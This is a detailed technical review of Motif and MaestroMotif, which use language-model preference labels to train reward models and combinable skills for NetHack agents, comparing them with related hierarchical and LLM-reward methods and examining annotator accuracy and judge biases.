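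The researchers then measured how closely learned rewards matched value functions in three environments. The learned rewards correlated with the value functions more strongly than the environment reward did, and the correlation rose as the agent's policy improved. One would expect this increase if the annotator judges a moment by what a competent player could do next, since an open door is worth little to an agent that doesn't yet know how to use it. For Wordle, the researchers wrote a near-optimal player in code and estimated its value function from many games. The learned reward correlated almost perfectly with that value function.

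A variant of Wordle shows that the correlation depends on what the annotator knows. When the researchers changed the meaning of the colours that mark right and wrong letters, the correlation became very poor. It recovered once they explained the new rules in the prompt.

This is good evidence that the learned rewards resemble value functions, but weaker evidence that the resemblance explains Motif's success. In Wordle, the coloured letters show how close the player is to the answer, so progress is much easier to judge than in NetHack. The language model also had to choose which moment showed more progress towards the goal, which is close to estimating a value. A description of a type of behaviour, like the Merchant's, might produce a reward that looks less like a value function. Adding a constant to the scores also doesn't change a correlation, although it can change what an agent learns.

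There is also some theory behind the idea. Klissarov and colleagues draw on earlier work that uses a guess $h$ at the value of the next state $s'$ to turn a long problem into a shorter one. The agent's reward and discount factor become

$$\tilde{r} = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde{\gamma} = \lambda\gamma,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the guess disappears and the original problem remains. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent effectively plans over about 100 steps, because $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Setting $\lambda = 0.9$ reduces this to about 9. If the guess equals the value function of the best policy, the shorter problem has the same solution as the original. The worse the guess, the further the solution can be from the best one.

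Motif doesn't follow this recipe exactly. It adds the learned reward without shortening the horizon, and it rewards the agent for being in a promising situation, not for improving on the previous one. An agent could then gain by repeatedly returning to promising situations. If the reward were the change in value, the loss from leaving such a situation would cancel the gain from entering it, apart from discounting. Motif instead uses the count to limit this problem.

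The theory also implies that the guess should be updated with data from the current policy, because it may be wrong in situations that only a better agent reaches. Motif's reward model stays fixed during training but still worked on these tasks, possibly because they end so early in the game that the recordings cover most of what the agent encounters.

### How many comparisons the reward needs

Klissarov and colleagues tested how few pairs Motif needs by discarding pairs in two ways. In the first test, they kept only pairs from games below a maximum score, which they lowered from 1,300 to 1,000, 700 and 400. In the second, they removed the same percentage of the lowest- and highest-scoring games, increasing it from 5% to 35% at each end.

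Agents still did well when the recordings were limited to a maximum score of 700, or when the top and bottom 25% were removed, so the reward model didn't need recordings of good play. This fits the idea that the knowledge comes from the annotator, while the recordings only supply events for it to label.

The collapse occurred with a maximum of 400 or with 35% removed from each end. The cause is unclear because these tests reduced both the number and the variety of pairs. A pair stays in the set only if both of its moments do. Removing 25% from each end keeps half of the moments and so about a quarter of the pairs, or 125,000. Removing 35% keeps about 9% of the pairs, or 45,000. The smaller set may have had too few labels, or the remaining games may have been too similar. Testing a random sample of 45,000 pairs from the full set would have distinguished between the two explanations.

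Results from ONI suggest that the number of labels may not have been the main problem. In one version of that system, the language model labels single messages as helpful or unhelpful, and a small network learns to predict the label. Zheng and colleagues discarded 99% of the labels, leaving fewer than 10,000 based on their reported labelling rates, and the agents performed about as well as before. However, those labels came from the agent's own play and were simpler than comparisons, so the number may not apply to Motif.

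Too much variety in the training messages can also hurt. In another test, Zheng and colleagues trained on comparisons, as Motif does, but stored each distinct message only once before drawing pairs. Each of the roughly 70,000 messages was then equally likely to appear in a pair, and the agents failed to learn. They did learn when the duplicates were kept. The researchers think that without duplicates, the blank message, which an agent sees constantly, hardly ever appeared in the comparisons, so the reward model had a poor estimate for the most common moment in the game.

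### Whether a larger annotator helps

Klissarov and colleagues compared Llama 2 annotators with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On the level 3 staircase task, agents succeeded more often with larger annotators. On the Oracle task, agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter annotator got the reward much more consistently than agents trained with the smaller two. The researchers concluded that better language models alone could improve the method.

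Model size made no significant difference when Zheng and colleagues reran the experiment with Llama 3.1 on the score and Oracle tasks. This is probably because these tasks require only modest knowledge, which the small Llama 2 models lacked and the small Llama 3.1 model had. An annotator needs to know that killing a newt is better than bumping into a wall, but knowing more about NetHack than that may rarely change a label. Other results from the ONI experiments support this explanation. The simple word-matching reward came close to Motif without a language model, and labelling single messages as helpful or unhelpful worked as well as ranking pairs. Zheng and colleagues note that the same useful messages come up repeatedly in the early game.

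The two studies are hard to compare, however, because only the Oracle task appears in both. That task is a poor measure of an annotator's judgment, since agents can get the reward without finding the Oracle. Zheng and colleagues didn't rerun the staircase task, where size had helped. They also used five training runs per model, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Running the small Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models side by side on the level 3 staircase would test the explanation directly.

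A smaller model also takes less compute, though the saving is less than the number of parameters suggests. Klissarov and colleagues' published code includes estimates that the smallest Llama 2 model needs 32 GPU-hours to annotate 100,000 pairs, a little under half the time the largest needs. A designer who needs only one reward can easily run the larger model. The saving matters more for a system with several skills, but judging pairs by their narrower descriptions may also require a more capable annotator than judging them by the game score.

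## How are several skills trained together and combined?

Motif's single reward suits a goal like playing well, because killing a monster or finding gold is good at almost any time. Many instructions call for actions that are useful only at certain times. In Discovery Hunger, a task in MaestroMotif's test suite, the agent must find the Gnomish Mines, eat there once it is hungry, and only then travel to the Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives. The Mines are a side branch reached by a staircase on one of levels 2 to 4 of the main dungeon, and the Delphi is on one of levels 5 to 9.

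Suppose the agent is on level 3 of the main dungeon. If it hasn't eaten in the Mines, it should look for the side staircase, and if it has, it should keep going down. A reward model that scores a single observation gives the same score in both cases. MaestroMotif's reward models also receive the change over the last 100 steps, but the meal may have happened long before that. A reward that tracked the whole game could distinguish the two cases, but the agent would still have to discover the full sequence by trial and error. Klissarov and colleagues argue that it is extremely hard to define a reward that both specifies such a task and is easy to learn from.

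MaestroMotif trains skills only for behaviours that make sense on their own, such as finding a staircase and going down. A short program records what has happened and selects which skill runs next.

### Skills as options

Reinforcement learning researchers usually define a skill as an option, which has three parts, $\omega = (\mathcal{I}_\omega, \pi_\omega, \beta_\omega)$:

- The initiation function $\mathcal{I}_\omega: \mathcal{S} \to \{0,1\}$ determines whether the skill may start in a given state.
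- The skill's own policy $\pi_\omega: \mathcal{S} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$ gives the probability of each action while the skill is active.
- The termination function $\beta_\omega: \mathcal{S} \to \{0,1\}$ determines whether the skill must stop.

The Merchant, for instance, may start only when a shopkeeper is nearby, while the Descender may start anywhere and would naturally stop once the agent reaches a lower level. The reward from the annotator's preferences shapes only $\pi_\omega$ and doesn't determine when a skill should start or stop.

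The policy over skills, $\pi: \mathcal{G} \times \mathcal{S} \to \Omega$, takes an instruction and the current state and picks one skill from the set $\Omega$. That skill runs until its termination function returns 1, and then the policy over skills picks again. If skills last 100 steps on average, a game of 10,000 steps needs only 100 choices, which makes planning much easier.

A fixed set of skills also has a cost. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, express it with a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric. Regret is the reward that an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Over $T$ game steps and $m$ choices of skill,

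$$\text{Regret}(T) = \text{Regret}_\Omega(m) + T\,(V^\star - V^\star_\Omega),$$

where $V^\star$ is the best value that any policy could achieve and $V^\star_\Omega$ is the best value achievable with the given skills, both counted per step. Better choices among the skills reduce only the first term. If no combination of skills produces the right behaviour, the agent keeps paying the second term for as long as it plays. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise designers to think in advance about what the finished agent should be able to do.

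### The four design phases

| Phase | What the designer writes | What the language model produces | What training produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | A description of each skill | Preference labels | A reward model for each skill |
| Starting and stopping | A summary of each skill and the rules for interrupting it | Code for the initiation and termination functions | Nothing |
| Training schedule | A strategy for alternating between skills | Code for a policy over skills to use during training | Nothing |
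| Skill training | Nothing new | Nothing | One network that can carry out all five skills |

The first phase repeats Motif's procedure for each description. In the next two phases, Llama 3.1 405B, a larger version of the annotator, writes the code.

The designer asks for conditions in the initiation functions of only two skills, the Merchant and the Worshipper. The model has to work out which character and colour represent a shopkeeper or an altar on NetHack's screen, and write code that looks for them around the player. The designer also specifies that the current skill must stop when either condition is true, so an agent that walks past a shop interrupts its exploration to trade.

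The training schedule also comes from the designer. Klissarov and colleagues tell the model to find a strategy that fully explores each of the first few levels, works down to a maximum depth and then returns to the top, with interruptions for shops and altars. The resulting program runs the Discoverer and then the Descender on each level. At the maximum depth it switches to the Ascender, and at the top it switches back.

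The final phase trains the skills with PPO. At each step, the agent gets a reward only from the active skill's reward model. A single network performs all five skills. It receives the observation and five numbers, one for each skill, with the active skill's number set to 1 and the others set to 0. The training command in Klissarov and colleagues' released code runs for four billion steps.

Klissarov and colleagues also had to change the game's controls. When an agent uses NetHack's eat command, the game asks which item to eat and lists the choices as letters. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* explains that the agent must match these letters to its inventory, which is very hard to learn. The researchers added a key that makes the agent eat or drink a random item. Every agent they trained had this key, so it doesn't favour MaestroMotif, but an instruction that involves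 eating would be much harder to follow without it.

### From an instruction to a program

Once the skills exist, MaestroMotif can attempt new tasks without further training, which the researchers call zero-shot control. The 405-billion-parameter model receives a task description, a summary of each skill and some existing code. It writes a few questions about the task, answers them, and then writes a policy over skills as a Python class.

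The model also writes a unit test, a small program that checks another program. The test imitates 20 turns of NetHack without running the game, for example by adding 1 to the depth whenever the Descender runs, and prints the skill and the depth at each turn. The model then checks whether the printout matches the requested strategy. If not, the model goes through its code line by line to find the fault and writes a new version, up to three times.

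Klissarov and colleagues report that generating a policy over skills takes 9,030 tokens (short chunks of text) on average. At the highest speed and lowest price they cite, this takes about nine seconds and costs about three cents. The process still needs some manual work. A user of the released code runs one script to generate the program and another to combine it with the initiation and termination functions, then puts the result in the right folder.

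The test works well for catching logical errors, such as a program that goes down and never comes back up. It is much less useful for catching wrong assumptions about the game, because the same model writes both the program and the imitation of NetHack. In the printed example, every attempt to go down succeeds immediately, whereas a real agent may get lost or die on the way. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't foolproof, and suggest giving the model records of actual play so it can revise its strategy.

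### Discovery Hunger in code and in play

The prompt for Discovery Hunger contains more than the instruction. It explains where the Mines branch off and points the model to two existing methods for travelling between the Mines and the main dungeon. It also suggests running the Discoverer in the Mines to find food, and heading for the Oracle's level immediately afterwards without exploring. Much of the plan is therefore already in the prompt. The code that Klissarov and colleagues print for this task works as follows:

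1. If the agent hasn't visited the Mines, go there. On the level with the side staircase, run the Descender. If the agent ends up one level lower in the main dungeon, run the Ascender and try again.
2. On arrival in the Mines, record the visit and run the Discoverer.
3. At the next choice, set the variable `eaten_food` to true and run the Discoverer again.
4. Return to the main dungeon and run the Descender until level 9.

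In the third step, the program mistakenly records that the agent has eaten before it has had a chance to, and never checks whether it is hungry. According to the prompt, such variables should change outside this part of the program, as if the game were updating them. Klissarov and colleagues then have the model write extra code that reads these values from the game. That code would fix the mistake if it updates the variable at every step. Otherwise, the agent can leave the Mines without eating, and success depends on whether it happens to eat while the Discoverer is in control.

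The program also takes as input the depth of the side staircase, which changes from game to game. If it gets this depth before the agent has found the staircase, it has information that a human player would not have.

In the game the researchers illustrate, the plan works. The agent explores the first few levels, finds the staircase and enters the Mines, where it fights monsters and collects items. After a few hundred turns it becomes hungry and eats. It then climbs back to the main dungeon and goes down to the Delphi. The program makes only a handful of decisions, and the trained network chooses the individual moves.

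### How well the combined agent performs

Klissarov and colleagues trained the skills three times and generated the code three times, which gave nine combinations. They compared the results with three kinds of agent that were trained separately for each task over several GPU-days. The first, Motif, learned from an annotator's preferences about the task. The second was rewarded for observations whose text resembled the task description, as measured by a pretrained text encoder. The third received the actual task reward plus the game score, which the other methods did not receive.

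| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained on the task | Text similarity | Task reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Reach the Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 | About 0 |
| Items identified by price | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Items identified as blessed, uncursed or cursed | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

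The first three rows are success rates and the others are average counts. Price is useful because a shopkeeper's offer helps a player identify an unknown item. MaestroMotif's standard errors on the navigation tasks are at most 1.7 percentage points. The nine runs share only three trained networks, so the true uncertainty may be larger, but not by enough to explain a gap between 46% and 9%.

Results on the composite tasks were lower:

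| Task | Instruction | MaestroMotif |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Exit | Alternate between the first three levels until you have 20 gold pieces and have defeated 25 monsters, then try to quit | 24.8% |
| Level Up & Sell | Stay on the first level until experience level 4, then find a shopkeeper, sell something you collected and survive 300 more steps | 7.1% |
| Discovery Hunger | Find the Mines, eat there after getting hungry, then reach the Delphi | 7.9% |

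The agents trained with Motif's reward, the agents trained with the text-similarity reward, and a language model that chose individual actions all scored zero on all three tasks. This is unsurprising for Discovery Hunger, because the task-trained Motif agents reached the Mines in 9% of games and the Delphi in 2% even when each was the only goal. If the two were independent, an agent would reach both in about 0.2% of games. The same calculation gives 13% for MaestroMotif, so its 7.9% success rate on the whole task, including the meal, is about what one would expect.

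Golden Exit is a better test of whether the program helps, because each part is fairly easy. Motif's agents can already fight monsters, pick up gold and take stairs. The difficulty is in keeping track of levels, gold and kills, and changing behaviour at the right moment. A program can do this easily with a few variables, whereas a network trained on a single reward has to learn to do it.

### Why the skills have to share a game

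Klissarov and colleagues compared their training method with one in which each episode used only one skill. The single-skill method performed significantly worse, and most of its skills failed to maximise their own rewards. The problem is probably exploration. A Merchant that plays alone from the start must find a shop before it can earn any reward for trading, so it also has to learn much of what the Discoverer and the Descender do. When the skills share an episode, the others bring the agent to the shop, and the Merchant only has to learn what to do there.

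The agent also learned the basic skills before the ones that depend on them, although nobody programmed this order. Early in training, the Discoverer and the Descender performed poorly, so the agent rarely reached a shop or an altar and the other skills got little practice. As the basic skills improved, the program activated the Merchant and the Worshipper more often, and these began to learn. Klissarov and colleagues call this an emergent curriculum. It depends on the schedule that the designer described, since a schedule that kept the agent on the first level would give the Merchant very little practice.

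The design of the network mattered just as much. Performance collapsed when the researchers had the skills share most of the network but gave each its own output layer, known as a head. They suspect that the skills interfered with each other because some are active far more often than others. The Discoverer is active almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper, so its updates may overwrite what the shared layers have learned about altars. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly, and it doesn't fully explain why a single shared output avoids the problem.

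Larger coding models produced better agents from the same skills. The unit test improved results with the 405-billion-parameter model but made no significant difference with smaller ones. A model that can't write a correct program may also be unable to recognise or fix its own errors. If so, newer models should write better policies over skills with little extra effort, but they can't make up for a Merchant skill that trades badly.

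*Discovering Temporal Structure* notes that writing the policy over skills as code may be simpler than learning it and require fewer resources. A user can also read the program and find mistakes like the one in Discovery Hunger, which would be much harder to find in the weights of a network.

### Where the advantage comes from

MaestroMotif had more human help than the agents it was compared with. Its designers chose five useful skills, decided when two of them should interrupt the others, and described a training schedule. To test whether this knowledge explained the results, Klissarov and colleagues put all of it, including the generated code, into the prompts of two baselines. Motif's success rate stayed at 9% for the Mines and fell from 2% to 1.7% for the Delphi. The success rate of the language model that played directly rose from 0.1% to 0.3% for the Mines.

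This control shows that the information isn't enough on its own. It doesn't show that human knowledge was unimportant, because Motif couldn't use most of it. Motif's annotator compares two isolated moments, so it can't apply advice about which skill should follow another, however clearly the prompt explains it. MaestroMotif turns the same advice into a program that controls the agent. The results suggest that human knowledge helps a lot when the system is built to use it.

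The choice of tasks also favours MaestroMotif. Klissarov and colleagues designed the benchmark, although they took its landmarks from a guide by a NetHack player and from the paper that introduced the research platform. The interaction tasks are scored on trades and identified items, which the Merchant and Worshipper skills were trained to produce. The training schedule already sends the agent through several levels and calls these skills when the agent meets a shopkeeper or an altar, so the new program needs to add little. The composite tasks are better evidence that the skills can be recombined, but their prompts also contain hints.

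The results also give little evidence about whether the annotator's preferences are the best source of rewards for the skills, because the main comparison has no agent with the same five skills and hand-written rewards. Such rewards would be easy to write for some skills. For example, Matthews and colleagues reward their agent for going up a level, which is almost exactly what the Ascender skill is meant to do and takes about one line of code. Preferences are more likely to be worth the effort for the Merchant and the Worshipper.

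Results with hand-written skills suggest that much of the advantage comes from having skills at all. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote a library of 78 NetHack skills in Python, without training them on any reward, and let language models choose among them during play. GPT-5 reached the Mines in 47% of games with these skills and in 3% when it chose individual commands. The setup differs too much from MaestroMotif's for a direct comparison with its 46%.

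Their study also tested incomplete libraries by removing one family of skills at a time. Performance generally dropped less for agents with access to individual commands than for agents limited to skills. MaestroMotif's program can't issue individual commands, so it has no alternative when none of its five skills can deal with a situation.

A single policy can do far better than the 3.2% reached by the agent trained on the task reward plus score. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* explains that many agents that maximise the score stay on easy levels and kill weak enemies, because the game creates new monsters endlessly. Matthews and colleagues instead rewarded an agent for each new part of the map it revealed, gave it a better interface and trained it for 40 billion steps, without using a language model. With this setup, a plain PPO agent entered the Mines in less than half of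 its games, and much more regularly with an additional reward for going up. However, it had ten times as many training steps as MaestroMotif's skills and a different set of controls.

### Learning the choice among skills

MaestroMotif's program doesn't change with experience, so it will keep calling the Descender even if the agent keeps dying below level 5 while using that skill. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) instead trained the policy that chooses among skills together with the skills. Their system processes game steps about 35 times faster than earlier hierarchical methods, which allowed them to train on 30 billion frames of NetHack. The resulting agents did significantly better than agents without a hierarchy.

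Matthews and colleagues extended this system. Their controller mixes five rewards instead of picking one at a time. The rewards are for revealing the map, going up, getting better armour, eating and gaining experience. An agent can then follow a mixture of exploration and caution, for example, that no single reward describes. Mixing reduces the second term in the regret formula because the same five rewards produce many more behaviours. Adding rewards improved this agent's performance, but the earlier system got worse as its list of skills grew, so designers of systems like MaestroMotif can't assume that adding a skill will do no harm.

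Matthews and colleagues also found that changing the controller's discount factor had little effect. With a factor close to 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, the hierarchical agent still beat a plain agent with a factor of 0.9995, a horizon of about 2,000 steps. If hierarchies helped by letting the controller plan further ahead, which is the usual explanation, a low factor should have made the agent much worse. They conclude that the benefit comes from better exploration. This may not apply in full to MaestroMotif, whose program has an explicit memory, but it fits the finding that each of its skills learns from the new places where the other skills take the agent.

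A learned controller needs a reward of its own, and it isn't obvious how to express an instruction about the order of subtasks in one. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, use two functions:

$$r_L(s, o, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_H(o^-, s, o).$$

The low-level reward $r_L$ scores an action $a$ in state $s$ while the agent carries out subtask $o$, so it can specify how to do the subtask. The high-level reward $r_H$ scores the choice of subtask $o$ given the previous one, $o^-$. MaestroMotif has something like $r_L$, because each skill has its own reward model, but it has no $r_H$ and uses code instead.

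Qian and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward $r(s,a)$ can't express some of these instructions. Suppose a robot should deliver a different item from the one it delivered last, but the state doesn't record the last delivery. The state can then be the same whether the robot last delivered an apple or an egg, so an ordinary reward must assign the same value to picking up an egg in both cases. The high-level reward receives the previous subtask, so it can assign different values. A programmer could also give an ordinary reward the missing information by adding the last delivery to the state.

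In their experiments, GPT-4o wrote the reward functions as code. The researchers compared a single reward with the two-level version in three simulated domains, and counted how many of the agents that completed the task also followed the instructions perfectly:

| Domain | Instructions | Single reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before the other; avoid danger zones while carrying them | 12.5% | 69% |
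| Household robot | Alternate between apples and eggs; keep away from a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 93% |

The kitchen result is the most informative, because a single reward could have expressed that instruction. The language model usually failed to write that reward correctly, since it had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. With subtasks such as "chop onion" already defined, the reward was much easier to write. Thirty people watched videos from two of the domains and rated how well the agents followed the instructions. For the chopping order, they gave agents with two-level rewards an average of 4.47 out of 5 and the others 1.70.

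The subtasks in these experiments were given in advance, and the kitchen agents also had fixed policies for carrying them out, so Qian and colleagues studied only part of the problem that MaestroMotif addresses. The two approaches could be combined, and Klissarov and colleagues had already suggested using Motif to learn a reward for the policy over skills. To do this, an annotator would have to compare choices or sequences of skills, because a single message rarely shows whether the agent chose the right skill.

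### Letting the language model design the skills

MaestroMotif still needs a person to decide which skills would be useful. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a language model, which reads a game's manual and proposes skills, each with the conditions it needs and the effects it should have. A planner puts the skills in order and reinforcement learning trains them. When a skill first succeeds, the model examines what happened and corrects the skill's description. Zabounidis and colleagues contrast this with MaestroMotif, which never revises a skill's specification after training begins.

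The researchers tested the system on Craftax, a survival game that borrows from NetHack. The language model's first plan for mining a diamond called for 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Agents found a diamond in 88% of games when the plan was corrected and 67% when it wasn't. The best competing method reached 47%. Corrections also helped when the researchers changed a recipe so that an iron pickaxe needed two pieces of iron. The success rate was then 86% with corrections and 5% without them.

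Each skill in this system is also trained to leave the agent in a good position for the next one. Rewards from later skills count towards the training of earlier ones, so an agent that collects iron but ends up nearly dead beside a monster receives less reward. However, the agents learned only what the plan required, so they skipped fights on the surface and then entered the dungeon less often than ordinary agents, which had learned to fight along the way. The system also needs the game state as a list of facts, such as how much wood the agent has, which many environments don't provide.

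*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) also removes the goal. Its system reads the game's source code, invents skills, and keeps those that the agent can learn. Each skill is a program that checks for success and names the skills to use when a requirement isn't met. A long run on the extended version of Craftax produced about 90 skills on average. As in MaestroMotif, a language model then combined the skills by writing a policy over them in code for each of four benchmark tasks. The agent scored 50.5 without training on these tasks, compared with 47.9 for an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then on each task.

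Both agents had protection against dying early, so these scores don't apply to the normal game. The comparison does show that coded policies over skills work outside NetHack and with a much larger set of skills. However, both successors use rewards that are programs checking facts in the game state, rather than rewards learned from preferences. Such programs work well for "has an iron pickaxe" but not for a skill like the Merchant's.

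## How closely do the learned rewards match the description?

A skill description goes through three conversions before it affects what an agent does. The annotator turns the description into preference labels, a network learns a reward from the labels, and reinforcement learning turns the reward into behaviour. Meaning can get lost in any of them. An agent that ignores its description may have had bad labels, a bad reward model or just too little practice, so each conversion needs its own check:

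| Conversion | How to check it | What the NetHack papers report |
|---|---|---|
| Description to labels | Compare the labels with those of people who know the game | A few sample answers, but no comparison with people |
| Labels to reward model | See whether the model ranks unfamiliar events correctly | Lists of high- and low-scoring messages, but no accuracy figure |
| Reward to behaviour | Count what the trained agents do | Gold, kills, depth and pet deaths, among others |

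The missing comparison with people would not take long. At ten seconds a pair, an experienced player could label 500 pairs in under an hour and a half.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, checked labels and reward models separately in small grid worlds, where a program can compute the right answer. The agent has to reach a goal, and in the harder worlds it first needs a key for each locked door. The researchers tested four annotators on 1,000 pairs of consecutive states, and then tested the reward models that had learned from their labels:

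| Annotator | One locked door: labels correct | One locked door: reward model correct | Two locked doors: labels correct | Two locked doors: reward model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 55% | 58% | 66% |
| Mixtral | 65% | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 97% | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The reward models were at least as accurate as the labels they were trained on, probably because a network that fits many labels averages out some of the random mistakes. If an annotator is right 65% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of five labels is right about 76% of the time. Mistakes that follow a pattern don't average out. If an annotator always mistook a staircase up for a way down, as Llama 2 did in one printed answer, the reward model would learn the same mistake however many pairs the annotator labelled.

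Moderate accuracy may also not be enough for an agent to learn from. With one query per pair, the labels from Llama 3 8B and Mixtral never led to successful training in the worlds with locked doors, even though Mixtral's reward model got 74% of pairs right in the easier of these worlds.

### Steering agents with a sentence

The best evidence for NetHack comes from changing the description and counting what the agents do. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three descriptions for Motif and compared the resulting agents with agents whose prompt gave no goal at all. They trained five agents for each description:

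| Agent | What the annotator should prefer | What it should never prefer | Change in the requested behaviour (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Maximising gold | Scoring in other ways, such as combat; going down | +106% gold (64% to 157%) |
| Descender | Going down as much as possible | Maximising the score, for example by combat; collecting any gold | +17% descents (9% to 26%) |
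| Monster Slayer | Combat, such as killing monsters | Collecting any gold; going down | +150% kills (140% to 161%) |

All three intervals are well above zero, so the description affects behaviour. The Descender probably gained least because an annotator without instructions already treats going down as progress.

These figures cover only half of each description. The Gold Collector's annotator had instructions never to prefer killing monsters, but the researchers report only how much gold the agent collected, so an agent that doubled its gold and also killed more monsters would look like a complete success.

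The researchers also identified the messages that rose most in the reward model's ranking compared with the prompt with no goal. For the Gold Collector, most were about coins or the sound of someone counting money, but "It's solid stone." rose too. The Monster Slayer's list included "You miss the newt." and "The jackal bites!" alongside successful hits. That reward favours being in a fight, whether or not the agent is winning, which is a reasonable interpretation of the phrase "engage in combat" in the description.

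The Descender's list is harder to explain. None of its ten messages mentions stairs or a lower level. Some concern doors, which are at least related to moving around, but others report a full moon, a tin or the player swapping places with a pet. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the language model treated the swap as a sign of swift movement. The list may make the reward look worse than it is, since a message about descending stairs was probably near the top already and couldn't rise much further. Still, a full moon has nothing to do with depth, so at least some of the change looks like noise.

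Zheng and colleagues ran a stricter test with ONI. One agent's goal was to collect gold without killing monsters, and another's was to kill monsters without collecting gold. They counted both behaviours for each agent, and each favoured the one it was supposed to perform. According to the text and the appendix, they used ONI-retrieval, although a label in the figure reads "ONI-classification". ONI-retrieval stores the language model's label for each message, helpful or unhelpful, in a table and looks it up during play. It has no reward model, so the result is evidence only about the labels and the training.

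The simple word-matching reward, which had come close to Motif on other tasks, failed on the same pair of goals. This "bag-of-words" reward adds up one vector for each word in the goal, does the same for the current message, and compares the directions of the two sums. Word order doesn't affect the sums, so "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold", which contain the same seven words, would produce the same reward. The goals in the experiment were longer and their vocabulary differed slightly, but the two agents still behaved almost identically.

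However, the language model's prompt included four labeled example messages as well as the goal, and the researchers changed the labels to suit each goal. The message "5 gold pieces." was labeled helpful for the gold goal and unhelpful for the combat goal. The language model therefore didn't have to infer from the description how to judge some of the most important messages.

### Pets, which the description leaves out

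Designers also want things they don't think to write down. Motif's default description doesn't mention pets, yet agents trained on its reward killed their pets much less often than agents trained on the game score. Klissarov and colleagues regard this as evidence that the reward captures human intuition. The reward model provides some support for this view, since it ranks messages about kicking a kitten or a little dog among the lowest.

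But the harmless event "You swap places with your kitten." also has one of the lowest scores. The low scores also can't have deterred the agents directly, because Motif sets every score below the median to zero, so an agent that kicks its kitten gets no reward but isn't penalized. A simpler explanation is that the game score rewards an agent for killing its pet and Motif's reward mostly doesn't. The agents would then have had little reason to either kill or protect the pet, which fits how widely the runs varied (± 25.1 percentage points around the average of 33.4%).

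The Monster Slayer's description removed even this mild restraint. "Really attack the little dog?", the game's prompt before the player hits a peaceful creature, was one of the ten messages that rose most. The annotator had followed its instructions, which favoured combat and made no exception for pets. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often these agents killed their pets, so it's unclear whether the change in the reward also changed the agents' behaviour.

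### Missing context

An annotator can apply a description only to the information it is given. In early experiments for MaestroMotif, Klissarov and colleagues found that NetHack's messages alone didn't give the annotator enough context for rewards specific to each skill, so they added the player's statistics and recent changes in them. When they removed the statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of the full system's. Removing only the recent changes caused a similar drop.

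The changes matter because the same value can be good or bad, depending on the previous value. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a player whose status is "hungry". A player who was well fed 100 steps ago has been neglecting food, while one who was fainting has just eaten. Similarly, a player on level 4 may have just arrived from level 3, as the Descender should, or from level 5.

It is unclear how much of the drop in performance came from worse labels. MaestroMotif's reward models normally receive the same information as the annotator, so they may have been affected too.

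Even in the full system, the Merchant's annotator can't detect a theft that isn't in the message, because the dungeon level and experience level don't show whether the player has an unpaid debt. A better language model wouldn't help, since honest and dishonest behavior can look identical to it.

Context also doesn't help an annotator that lacks knowledge of the domain, such as FLAN-T5, which misidentified NetHack as a shooter. Many of its labels would still be right, since "You kill the newt!" sounds like success in almost any game. The mistakes would be in events whose meaning depends on the rules, and a designer might not notice them from an agent's overall score.

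### Long messages and the order of the pair

Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages and warned that this could make the reward worse, but they don't give a figure for the bias. It can't be overwhelming, because "The door opens." is among the highest-ranked messages and a long scolding that ends "let it not happen again" is among the lowest. Some preference for length may be reasonable, since a longer message often reports more events.

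Later language models seem to have only a mild bias toward longer text, at least when they judge chatbot answers. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. Game messages are much shorter, so the figure may not apply to them. A direct test would be to describe the same event at different lengths and see whether the label changes.

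The order in which the annotator sees the two moments could matter more. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) describes a test in which four language models compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an extreme case where changing the order moved one judge's accuracy on a benchmark by 46.2 percentage points. Models that judge images have the same problem. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports a gap of 30.2 points even for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

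The effect of an answer's position depends heavily on the set-up. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first position, but *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found one for the second. When language models ranked five answers at once in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, close to the 20% expected without bias.

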